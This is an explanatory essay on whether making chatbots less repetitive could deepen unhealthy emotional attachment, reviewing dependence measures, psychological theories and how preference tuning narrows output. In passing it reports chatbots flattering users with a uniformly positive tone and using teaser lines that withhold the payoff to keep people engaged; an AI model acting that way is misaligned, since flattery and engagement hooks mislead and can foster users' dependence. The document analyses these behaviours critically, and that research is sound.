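# Does making chatbots less predictable raise the risk of unhealthy attachment?

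## The question and the terms it needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. These chatbots repeat phrases, openings and ideas far more often than human writers do. Many users find the repetition irritating, and developers are working to remove it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Some users come to depend on a chatbot in ways that harm them. The repetition may have protected people by reminding them that they were talking to a machine. If so, making chatbots less predictable would increase the risk of harmful dependence.

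Suppose a woman confides in a chatbot every night. Whether she writes about a quarrel with her sister or a bad day at work, each reply restates what she said, tells her that her feelings make sense, and only then turns to advice. After two weeks, she knows how a reply will begin before it appears.

Her experience would be ordinary. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, gave three language models 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support, and human raters marked what each phrase of the replies did. Between 88% and 92% of the replies contained one sequence, which sometimes began with an expression of sympathy, then paraphrased and validated the poster's feelings, then offered advice or information. The same sequence appeared in 61% of replies by human writers. People gave the models' replies average empathy ratings of 4.14 to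 4.20, against 3.71 for the human ones. Because the woman writes every night, she can tell that tomorrow's reply will follow the same plan, which someone who reads a single reply cannot.

The hypothesis that the repetition protects her has five links:

1. Preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, narrows what the chatbot writes.
2. The user notices the pattern.
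3. She reads the pattern as a sign of a machine.
4. She therefore sees less of a person in the chatbot.
5. Her bond with it is weaker as a result.

If all five claims are true, removing the repetition removes a protection. Because the argument needs all five, it is weaker than it sounds. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true would give all five together about a 33% chance. Even if the argument fails, that would not show that varied chatbots are safe, because variety could strengthen a bond in another way, such as by making conversation more enjoyable.

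Some evidence supports the middle of the chain. In the user reports behind *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), "scripted" was the third most frequent term, with 1,378 mentions, and users were disappointed that their companion did not feel real. Those reports also describe non sequiturs and confused pronouns, so malfunctions may have made companions feel unreal as much as repetition did. Other users may never notice a pattern. Bekker suggested in TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn't just hyping you up* that some people don't realize ChatGPT takes the same overly positive tone with everyone, and so come to feel that it cares about them. Because each user sees only their own conversations, a phrase that millions of people receive can look personal to each of them.

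### Four things that can be predictable

"Predictable" can describe a chatbot's wording, its ideas, its character or its payoff, and a change to one need not touch the others.

A chatbot has wording variety to the extent that its phrasing changes while the content and warmth of its replies stay the same. In an example of repeated wording, ChatGPT often answers Chinese speakers with a line that translates as "I will catch you steadily", according to a Wired report that Wilkins cites in *Don't Fall*.

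A reply's ideas are what it offers and does for the reader, however it is phrased. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how often a supportive move, such as validating a feeling or giving advice, reappears in the next reply of an emotional-support conversation. The probability was 0.50 to 0.56 for language models and 0.27 for human supporters. A standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning barely distinguished the two groups. Zhan and colleagues also found that training models to vary their words did little to vary their moves. A developer could therefore remove every stock phrase from a chatbot and still have it repeat the same sequence of paraphrase, validation and advice every night.

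Character is the chatbot's personality, manner and memory, and character consistency is how stable these are from one conversation to the next. A friend can have a steady character and still word each greeting differently.

Payoff is how satisfying the next reply will be. Reward uncertainty is not knowing the payoff in advance, and it has little to do with variety of wording. A gambler at a slot machine, for example, knows what the reels look like but not whether they will pay. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, cite earlier research that lists rewards on an irregular schedule among the features of online technology that promote addictive use.

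Changes to ChatGPT show that these kinds of predictability can vary separately. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), OpenAI said it was cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." and presented a reply without the line "you're not broken" as an improvement. That would make ChatGPT's wording less predictable, but OpenAI also said it was working to keep the chatbot's personality more consistent across conversations and updates. Later that month, according to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI also reduced teaser lines such as "You'll never believe…". A user could know the wording of those lines and still want to see what came next, because they held back the payoff.

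### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

Suppose a model has three ways to open a comforting reply, with invented probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The chance that a user sees the first opening seven nights in a row is under 1%. If training shifts the probabilities to 95%, 4% and 1%, that chance rises to about 70%. A developer can partly reverse this shift with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become roughly 76%, 16% and 8%, and the chance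 of seven identical nights drops to about 15%. But the higher temperature also makes unlikely words more likely in everything the model writes, including wrong words. And if all three openings validate the user's feelings, the user gets validation every night at any temperature.

The training that produces such shifts is usually preference tuning. The University of Toronto's *Why ChatGPT always agrees with us and why it matters* explains that after a model has learned from large amounts of online text, developers refine it to respond in ways that people find helpful, polite and safe. In the common version, raters choose the better of two answers. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. A rater who sees a pleasant phrase once has no reason to mark it down for appearing in a thousand other conversations. A speaker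 in Wilkins' article makes a similar complaint, that nobody knows how to convey that a good piece of writing stops being good when the model produces it ten times.

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's output to a few typical answers when many would be acceptable. A stylistic tic is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than people do. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such tic, a surge of goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors, to a reward the company had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality.

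### Attachment and its signs

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A cue of artificiality is anything in a chatbot's behaviour that reminds the user, by design or not, that the chatbot is a machine. Such cues work against anthropomorphism. An "AI" label is one example and, under the hypothesis above, an overused opening line is another.

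A parasocial bond is a one-sided sense of relationship with a performer, character or system that does not know the person in return. The idea comes from the study of broadcast audiences and fits chatbots imperfectly, because a chatbot, unlike a newsreader, replies to the user and may store what they said last month. The relationship is still one-sided in that the user is emotionally invested in, and relies on, a system that has not been shown to have feelings.

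Such a bond counts as unhealthy attachment only when it is marked by harm. Signs include distress when the chatbot is unavailable, loss of control over use, and withdrawal from other people. Nguyen and colleagues similarly hold that emotional reliance becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy, and they set no threshold for the amount of use. They also count harm separately from the behaviour that might lead to it. In 114 conversations donated by users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI, they found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance in 63.2% and visible harm in 10.5%. Most conversations with such behaviour therefore showed no visible harm, though harm can also happen where no transcript would show it.

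A single sign is weak evidence of unhealthy attachment. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and lost sleep. But people also grieve when a friend moves away, and that doesn't prove the friendship was unhealthy. Distress is stronger evidence when it comes with loss of control or a shrinking social life.

### Measuring dependence

Researchers mostly measure emotional dependence by questionnaire. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by distress at separation from the chatbot and a perceived need for it, and uses a separate scale for problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences. The statements below show the range of items in such questionnaires. The first three come from the questionnaire that Milton and colleagues gave to 290 Americans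 aged 18 to 25. The other two come from the LLM-D12, a twelve-item scale that Tran, El-Haj and colleagues tested on 386 people in Spain (*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, 2026).

| Statement | Scale | What agreement records |
|---|---|---|
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | Affective Dependence Scale | Felt need |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | AI Dependence Scale | Distress at separation |
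| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Absorption |
| "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | LLM-D12, relationship part | Closeness |
| "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" | LLM-D12, instrumental part | Reliance for tasks |

Someone who says they treat a chatbot as a genuine companion is reporting closeness, which does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Tran and colleagues likewise note that dependency, as they define it, does not necessarily imply dysfunction. According to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), the LLM-D12 also leaves out the total loss of control that clinical measures of addiction require. The inventory in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) is even further from a measure of harm. Its six parts, drawn from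 52 interviews, include seeking closeness and experiencing intimacy, so a high score indicates a strong bond, whether healthy or unhealthy.

Other scales don't separate the purposes of use. Tran and colleagues object that a person who relies on a chatbot to work faster and one who relies on it to cope with loneliness can receive the same "problematic use" score. Users' answers in a study by Milton and colleagues show the same confusion. Of the 290 participants, 74 called themselves dependent on chatbots, yet on average these 74 disagreed with the items on the dependence scales. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship. The participants described dependence as turning to a chatbot constantly, using it to save effort, and handing over to it their learning, their decisions and some of the work of managing feelings. This overlaps only partly with emotional attachment. Items borrowed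 from other scales may also fit chatbots poorly. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* uses five statements from scales for human relationships and for robots, replacing the partner or robot with the language model, which assumes that dependence on a chatbot takes the same form.

Low scores also make effects hard to detect. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the 981 participants averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week of use. Because most people scored near the minimum, a protective effect could lower the average only slightly, and serious problems in a few users could easily go unnoticed in it.

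How much people like or use a chatbot doesn't measure how much they depend on it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had British adults talk to chatbots for four weeks and compared versions that sought a relationship with versions that avoided one. People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same month, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A study that measured only enjoyment would have missed this growing difference in sadness.

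Frequency of use is also a misleading measure of dependence. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial more dependent, but two people can talk to a chatbot equally often and need it to very different degrees. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) asked about frequency and dependence separately in a survey of 427 people in Guangzhou aged 60 or over. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not. Among the users, the more dependent were lonelier, even after adjusting for how often they used it. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether dependence makes people lonely or loneliness makes them dependent. It does show that counting users or hours could lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring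 dependence.

A rival to the five-link hypothesis holds that people may attach to a chatbot's familiar, reliable manner, so a more surprising chatbot would produce weaker attachment. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that users strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality had openly rebelled when it changed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns designers that a stable personality can intensify attachment.

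## What psychological theories predict

The five-link hypothesis draws on a theory of anthropomorphism in which unpredictable objects seem more human, while its rival draws on research on how broadcast audiences come to see a regular performer as a friend. Research on infants, gambling and humanlike robots adds further predictions. Psychologists developed these ideas before chatbots could converse fluently, so most of what follows about repeated wording extends their theories to a new case.

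### Seeing a mind in what one cannot predict

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in *On Seeing Human* (2007). Their premise was that people know more about human beings than about anything else, and use this knowledge to make first guesses about other things. The first factor, elicited agent knowledge, is how easily this knowledge comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. The other two factors are motives. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, and sociality motivation is the wish for company.

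Effectance, the desire to understand and predict one's surroundings, can lead people to see minds in unpredictable things. A driver whose car fails to start on some cold mornings may say that it hates the winter, which gives him an explanation and a rough way to predict when it will fail again. *Mirages* (2023), a paper on anthropomorphism in dialogue systems, says that ascribing intentions to a system likewise reduces uncertainty and makes people more confident that they can predict it. Someone who already knows how a chatbot's reply will begin therefore gains less from imagining a mind behind it.

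Each repeated phrase could also make a chatbot seem slightly less human by teaching the user more about it. In the three-factor theory, as *Mirages* summarises it, seeing something as human may be a default that people correct as they learn more about it. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, list regularity, uniformity and rigidity among the traits that people consider typical of machines. They also suggest that people may attribute fewer human traits to robots as they gain experience with them and learn how they work.

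But sociality motivation gives lonely users a reason to see the chatbot as a companion however it words its replies. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) likewise lists users' social motives, alongside a system's appearance and conversational ability, as possible influences on how human it seems. Under this theory, repetition could therefore protect people, but there is least reason to expect it to protect the users who most want company.

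The effect of unpredictability should also depend on what the user cannot predict. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter on the wish for predictability, Waytz uses an old description of people who are in "ignorance of causes" and anxious about their future fortune. Neither condition holds when a chatbot opens with "That sounds hard" one night and "What a day" the next, because the user has nothing at stake in the difference and no urge to explain it. If the chatbot is affectionate one night and curt the next, the change is puzzling and matters to her, so she may well attribute it to a mood. The theory thus predicts a larger effect from an unstable character or an uncertain reward than from varied wording. Varied ideas should have an intermediate effect, since an unexpected suggestion can make a user wonder why the chatbot made it.

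Even a chatbot with predictable wording can leave a user puzzled, because the user cannot see what produces that wording. *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics*, a paper on service robots, attributes uncertainty about robots to their novelty, to behaviour that defies expectations and to causes that people do not know or cannot observe.

A user may be able to predict what a chatbot will say but not control it, as when it keeps calling her feelings valid after she has told it to stop. Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020), in *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, note that people are more likely to anthropomorphise things that do not work as intended, because blaming the thing's mind restores a sense of control. On that account, a stylistic tic that continues despite the user's instructions could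 make a chatbot seem stubborn, and therefore more human. Repetition would then make the chatbot seem less like a person only if the user did not mind it or could switch it off.

Direct tests of whether unpredictability makes robots seem more human have given mixed results. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel, 2019) tested this theory against the competing idea that people see more of themselves in a robot that moves as they do. Each of the 53 participants had two sessions with a robot, one moving their head in step with it and one out of step. For half of them, the robot led with randomly generated movements. If unpredictability makes a robot seem human, the out-of-step robot should have seemed more human, but the difference in movement changed neither participants' ratings of the robot's mind nor the amount of money they chose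 to share with it. The study was planned around an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one, and Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have been at fault. Random head movements are also a poor substitute for conversation, because people don't need to explain them.

*Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious difficulty for the simple rule that unpredictable things seem minded. Eighty people in Britain watched short videos of two wheeled robots that looked like small vehicles. One robot always stopped in the gap between two neighbouring boxes, while the other stopped beside any of the more distant boxes. Viewers could learn where the first robot would end up but not where the second would, yet they credited the first with more capacity both to plan and to feel.

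Pohl and colleagues had meant the first robot to show equifinality, reaching the same goal by different means. Equifinality explains why behaviour looks intelligent better than unpredictability does. People seem to look for a steady aim pursued flexibly, and a robot that stops anywhere shows no aim. A chatbot would show both the aim and the flexibility if it consistently tried to comfort the user, for example, and changed its words to suit the situation, whereas changing its words at random would show only variation.

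Another of their experiments suggests a different interpretation of repetition. One robot pushed aside every box it met, while another stopped on contact. Viewers rated the robot that stopped as more intelligent, more capable of planning and more sensitive to its surroundings. Pohl and colleagues think the pushing robot seemed to be bumping into things mindlessly. A chatbot that responds to a bereavement and a missed bus with the same validation may give a similar impression. In that case, the problem is its insensitivity to what the user wrote, and predictability is only a side effect. Varying the chatbot's wording would then do little to make it seem human unless what it said also fitted the situation better.

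### A planning mind or a feeling one

Even if unpredictability makes people see a mind in a chatbot, it may not be the kind of mind they become attached to. Psychologists distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and intend, from experience, the capacity to feel. A chess program may seem to have a lot of agency but no experience. A user who feels that a chatbot cares about her is attributing experience to it.

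Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, asked Americans to think about a foreign country with the goal of either predicting what it would do or forming a friendly connection with it. In one experiment, 224 people divided an imaginary $100 million between teams studying an enemy country's capacities. Those asked to predict gave $66 million to the study of planning and purposeful action and $34 million to the study of emotion and feeling. Those asked to connect gave $60 million and $40 million. A third experiment, in which 306 people thought about China, found a similar shift in focus.

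These experiments measured priorities, so a higher score for planning meant a lower score for feeling. The last experiment, about Iran, measured the two separately on scales from 1 to 7. People who had been thinking about prediction rated Iran's capacity to plan at 5.38, against 5.31 for those thinking about friendship, which is no real difference. They rated its capacity to feel lower, at 4.22 against 4.63, a gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the wish for closeness may have drawn attention to feelings, while the wish to predict did not noticeably raise ratings of Iran's capacity to plan.

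For chatbots, this weakens the argument that unpredictability leads to attachment. A user who is puzzled by a chatbot may start to wonder what it intends, and it is harder to love a machine that seems calculating than one that seems caring. The participants who thought about predicting Iran also rated it less trustworthy than the others did (2.58 against 3.23). But their instructions included language about outsmarting the country and gaining mastery over it, so the distrust could come from hostility or from the wish to predict. Waytz and Young also changed people's goals and not the countries' behaviour, so their work shows what people look for when they want to predict something and is only indirect evidence of what they see when it surprises them.

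Wanting to predict behaviour also differs from wanting to explain it. Harris and colleagues showed people videos of moving shapes that helped or hindered one another. When participants explained what had happened, they described the harmful shapes in more human terms than the helpful ones. When they predicted what the shapes would do next, they described the helpful shapes in more human terms. A supportive chatbot is more like the helpful shapes, so users may think about its mind mainly when they try to guess its next move. A familiar script leaves them little to guess. This favours the five-link hypothesis, although comforting replies are very different from moving shapes, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

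### Regular performance and familiar people

The idea of the parasocial bond comes from Donald Horton and Richard Wohl's *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956). They argued that viewers felt they knew television hosts they had never met because a host appeared at regular times, spoke as if to each viewer alone, and kept the same character from one broadcast to the next. Viewers made the programme part of their daily routine and built up a history with the host. Horton and Wohl thought the host even had an advantage over real friends, because his character followed a formula and would not suddenly change.

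This predicts the opposite of the three-factor theory. A formula makes the relationship dependable, so making a chatbot less predictable would weaken the bond. The effect should be strongest for character. Viewers enjoy a new joke every night, but they would be dismayed if the host became cold and sarcastic. Less predictable ideas should matter less, although a familiar order of events is part of a programme's appeal. Less predictable wording can weaken or strengthen the bond. Viewers may look forward to a catchphrase or fixed greeting as a ritual, but the chat in between has to sound spontaneous to pass for conversation. A less predictable payoff should weaken the bond, because viewers return when they can count on the host to be good company.

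The comparison with a host is weakest for a chatbot's replies. A host's greeting isn't a response to anyone, but a user who confides in a chatbot expects it to respond to her particular problem. If she gets the same three sentences about her sister as she got about her job, she may conclude that nothing was listening. Repeated replies could therefore weaken a bond, even if repeated greetings could strengthen it. Parasocial theory gives good reason to expect that a consistent character will attract people, but much less reason to expect that stock replies will.

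Horton and Wohl considered a parasocial bond unhealthy only when it replaced a person's social life or defied reality. This is close to the distinction between a strong bond and a harmful one.

Uncertainty reduction theory gives a related reason why familiarity should bring people closer. Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed it in 1975 to explain conversations between strangers. Strangers don't know what the other person is like or will do, so they ask questions and watch each other. As their uncertainty falls, they like each other more and talk about more intimate things. The theory implies that a user quickly learns what to expect from a chatbot with a steady character, but becomes uncertain again if that character keeps changing. Changes in exact wording should matter little, because people can usually feel they know a friend without knowing what the friend will say next.

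This theory and the three-factor theory both start from the premise that people dislike uncertainty. Both can be right, because a person may see more of a mind in someone erratic and still like them less. The fourth and fifth links of the hypothesis, from seeing less of a person to having a weaker bond, assume that seeing a mind in someone and liking them go together.

The communication scholar Michael Sunnafrank objected in 1986 that liking depends on what people learn, not just how much. A user who learns that a chatbot tells everyone they are brave becomes more certain about it but likes it less. Uncertainty can also increase attraction. In *"He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not . . . "* (2011), Erin Whitchurch, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert told 47 female students that men at other universities had looked at their Facebook profiles. They told some of the women that the men they were about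 to see had liked them a lot, some that the men had found them average, and others that it could be either. The women who did not know were the most attracted to the men. But these women were uncertain about a reward, namely whether the men liked them, and the researchers did not vary how the men expressed themselves.

### Reliable and unreliable comfort

Attachment theory distinguishes strong bonds from anxious ones. The psychiatrist John Bowlby held that infants are born inclined to stay close to a caregiver when frightened or tired. The caregiver is a refuge in distress and a base for exploring. Through repeated experience, the child learns whether to expect comfort. Later researchers applied the same idea to adults and their partners.

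Mary Ainsworth tested how infants respond when their mother leaves an unfamiliar room and then returns, and linked the differences to how the mothers behaved at home. Infants whose mothers responded reliably tended to seek comfort on reunion, settle and go back to playing. She called these infants secure. Infants whose mothers regularly rebuffed them tended to avoid contact. Those whose mothers responded inconsistently were more likely to cling, protest and remain upset. The usual explanation for this clinging and protest is that a child who cannot count on comfort has to watch for it constantly and demand it loudly.

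By this reasoning, a reliably warm chatbot would produce a calm bond, and one that was warm only at times would produce an anxious bond. The anxious bond is closer to unhealthy attachment, whose signs include distress at separation and constant checking. Varied wording should matter little, just as a child learns the same thing about whether a parent will come if the lullaby changes every night. Varied ideas should do no harm either, so long as the response still fits the need. The risk comes from a chatbot whose character is unstable or that leaves the user unsure whether it will meet their need. A software update that made a gentle companion brisk would be far more disturbing than new opening lines.

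A perfectly reliable chatbot may still be unsafe. In Bowlby's account, a secure base helps a child to leave it and explore. A parent encourages this, and also gets tired, goes to work and introduces the child to other people. A chatbot that is always available could provide refuge without encouraging the user to leave. With no reason to call anyone else, the user might then withdraw from other people, which can be a sign of unhealthy attachment even if she feels no anxiety.

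The link between reliable care and secure attachment is also weaker than popular accounts suggest. *Sensitivity and Attachment* (1997), by Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn, combined the results of dozens of studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between mothers' sensitivity and infants' security. Sensitivity therefore accounts statistically for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the differences in security between infants. Adults have had decades of other relationships before they use a chatbot, so its behaviour probably accounts for no larger a share of the differences in their attachment, and perhaps a smaller one. A person who already fears abandonment may become anxious about a chatbot even if it never lets her down.

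### Varied answers and slot machines

*The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), a paper from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, links varied answers to compulsive use. It compares asking a chatbot a question to pulling the lever of a slot machine, because the same question can get a different answer each time. In this account, users keep trying because they can't predict the next answer and it might be better.

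The relevant psychology comes from experiments on animals. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food for pecking at a disc. When the number of pecks required changed unpredictably, the birds pecked fast and steadily, and kept going long after the food stopped. A bird that has received food for every peck notices sooner that the food has stopped. Slot machines pay out on a similarly irregular schedule.

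Those experiments varied the reward. The argument about chatbots therefore has to assume that varied answers also vary in how satisfying they are, but they can be equally satisfying. Suppose chatbot A chooses at random among ten opening lines, and every reply it gives is worth 7 out of 10 to the user. Chatbot B always opens with the same line, but half of its replies are worth 10 and half are worth 4. Both chatbots' replies average 7, but the value of A's replies never varies, while the value of B's has a standard deviation of 3. B is therefore more like a slot machine, even though its opening line is more predictable.

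Varied wording sometimes makes the reward vary too. For example, a user may hope that her companion chatbot will say it missed her. If it says so on some nights and not on others, she receives that reward on an irregular schedule. Some services also let users request another version of a reply, which makes trying again almost as easy as pulling a lever. The effect also depends on how the variety is produced. Raising the temperature increases reward uncertainty because it introduces wrong words, whereas training a model to phrase equally good replies in different ways need not increase it.

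Repetition could even create some of the uncertainty. If a stock phrase pleases a user the first time and bores her the twentieth, a rare reply that departs from the script becomes something to wait for. Making every reply fresh would make the replies more rewarding on average, and might make them more consistently rewarding. She could then enjoy the chatbot more but have less reason to keep chatting, as a gambler keeps playing, in the hope of an occasional reward.

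The larger weakness of the slot-machine argument is that almost everything people enjoy rewards them irregularly. Conversations with friends are sometimes dull and sometimes wonderful, but few people would call friendship an addiction for that reason. A slot machine combines irregular reward with rapid play, frequent losses and no natural end. A chatbot is also fast and has no natural end, but preference tuning pushes it towards pleasing the user every time rather than producing frequent losses. The argument also concerns compulsive use more than affection. A person can keep playing a slot machine without feeling anything for it, and this difference between wanting something and liking it matters in trials of humanlike chatbots.

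### Almost-human text

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, but feel uneasy when a robot is almost human and something about it is still wrong. He called this dip in warmth the uncanny valley, and thought the warmth would return once the likeness was complete. If repetition is what is wrong with an otherwise humanlike chatbot, it may protect users by making them uneasy, and removing it would bring them closer to fully accepting the chatbot.

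One explanation of the uncanny valley is mismatch, meaning that people are disturbed when some features of a thing are human and others are not, as when a lifelike face has glassy eyes. Another is that people have difficulty deciding what kind of thing it is. A chatbot might create a mismatch if its grammar is perfect and its tone is kind, but it repeats a sentence from the night before word for word. *Mirages* cites research in which the benefits of humanlike design fall sharply when a machine fails to imitate realistic human behaviour.

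There are better reasons to doubt that repetition puts a chatbot in the uncanny valley. A user sees a glassy eye and a lifelike face at the same time, but she has to remember earlier replies to notice repetition, and she may then feel bored or annoyed rather than uneasy. People also repeat themselves without seeming eerie, as when a doctor asks every patient, "And how long has this been going on?" Above all, a user who knows she is talking to a machine expects some regularity, which Phillips and de Visser list as a machine trait. An eerie feature would make her less sure what the chatbot is, but repetition may confirm that it is a machine.

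That last possibility reverses the prediction. If repetition keeps a chatbot on the machine side of the valley, removing the repetition could push the chatbot in and make users more uneasy. If the chatbot is already in the valley, removing the repetition could bring it out on the human side. The theory fits either result unless someone first establishes where the chatbot is on the curve. Mori drew that curve for bodies and movements. Some researchers have since looked for eeriness in text chatbots, but a repeated phrase is not the sort of fault Mori described.

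A single scale from machine to human may be too simple. Huang and Ma (2025), in *Love Me or Fear Me*, studied 100 people's responses to humanoid robots and found that humanlike looks and humanlike behaviour had contrasting effects on willingness to interact with the robots. People can judge a chatbot without a body only by its behaviour, so findings about robots' looks may not apply to it.

### The predictions side by side

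The theories disagree partly because they concern different outcomes. The three-factor theory is about whether users see a mind in the chatbot, parasocial theory and uncertainty reduction are about closeness, and attachment theory is about whether a bond is calm or anxious. The slot-machine argument is about loss of control. A change could therefore make a chatbot seem more human while making users less fond of it.

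Each cell in the table gives the likely effect of making one feature less predictable while the other three stay the same. No theory predicts a large effect from varying wording alone. The strongest predictions concern character and payoff, and developers can remove stock phrases without changing either.

| Theory | Less predictable wording | Less predictable ideas | Less predictable character | Less predictable payoff |
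|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-factor theory | Slightly more mind seen, if the repetition had looked mechanical | More mind seen, if the ideas fit the situation | More mind seen, though perhaps a calculating one | More mind seen, because the user has a stake in explaining it |
| Parasocial theory | Little change, apart from the loss of familiar rituals | Slightly weaker bond | Much weaker bond | Weaker bond |
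| Uncertainty reduction | Little change | Slightly less liking | Less liking | Less liking, though doubt about being liked can attract |
| Attachment theory | No change | No change, if replies still meet the need | More anxious bond | More anxious bond |
| Slot-machine argument | No change, unless a phrase is itself the reward | No change, unless some ideas please far more than others | No change, unless warmth varies too | More compulsive use |
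| Uncanny valley | Either direction, depending on how human the chatbot already seems | Either direction, for the same reason | More unease, if the changes seem inhuman | No clear prediction |

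## How repetitive chatbot writing is and where the repetition comes from

The theories predict different effects for wording, ideas, character and payoff, so it matters which of them became repetitive through training. Researchers have mostly measured wording and ideas. In a detailed study of one model family, training reduced the variety of ideas far more than the variety of wording.

### Counting repetition

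Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that in a dataset of stories written by GPT-4, 59% begin with "Once upon a time". When they asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 openly available models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The models could produce many more words than they usually used. Counting each word once per poem, the most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all content-word appearances, compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. But that collection is much smaller and is by accomplished poets, so ordinary writers might be closer to the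 models.

Such counts only work if someone knows which phrase to look for. A more general method compares a model's answers with one another. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. In the earlier example of a model with three comforting openings, these could be "That sounds hard" (50%), "What a day" (30%) and "I'm sorry" (20%). The chance of a match is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Dividing 1 by this number gives the effective number of choices, which is about 2.6 here and would be exactly 3 if the openings were equally likely.

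Two answers can also mean the same thing without sharing a sentence. To detect this, researchers convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between the lists measures variety of meaning. A related measure, the Vendi score, turns the distances into an effective number of different answers, so sixteen answers score 1 if they all mean the same thing and 16 if they are unrelated. These measures miss some kinds of repetition, including the repeated supportive moves that Zhan and colleagues counted.

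### Why familiar answers win

One explanation for mode collapse is that the people who rate a chatbot's answers favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it arises because people tend to find text that is easy to process truer and better. They show how the bias could make a model's answers less varied even if everything else in the training worked perfectly.

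Their argument treats a rater's score for an answer as the sum of two parts:

score = *q* + *a* log *p*

Here *q* is the answer's true quality, *p* is the probability that the base model (the model before developers refine it) would give that answer, and *a* is the strength of the bias. If *a* is above zero, a typical answer scores higher than an equally good but unusual one.

Developers do not train a chatbot to maximise this score alone. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which discourages the chatbot from producing strange text that happens to score well. If the tuned model gives an answer with probability *t*, and the penalty has strength *b*, training maximises the average of this quantity over the model's answers:

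*q* + *a* log *p* − *b* log(*t*/*p*)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for *t* gives the result:

*t* is proportional to *p*^(1 + *a*/*b*) × exp(*q*/*b*)

The second factor is the same for equally good answers, so it cancels out. Without typicality bias, the tuned model would give these answers in the same proportions as the base model. The bias raises the exponent above 1, which makes answers that were already common more common.

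Suppose the three openings above are equally good and *a*/*b* is 1. The exponent is then 2, which means squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. "That sounds hard" rises from 50% to about 66%, "What a day" falls from 30% to 24%, and "I'm sorry" falls from 20% to 11%. The effective number of choices falls from 2.6 to 2.0. The chance that a user sees "That sounds hard" seven nights in a row rises from under 1% to about 5%. If the penalty were ten times weaker, the exponent would be 11 and "That sounds hard" would open 99.6% of replies. A mild bias among raters can therefore produce almost total repetition if the penalty for departing from the base model is small.

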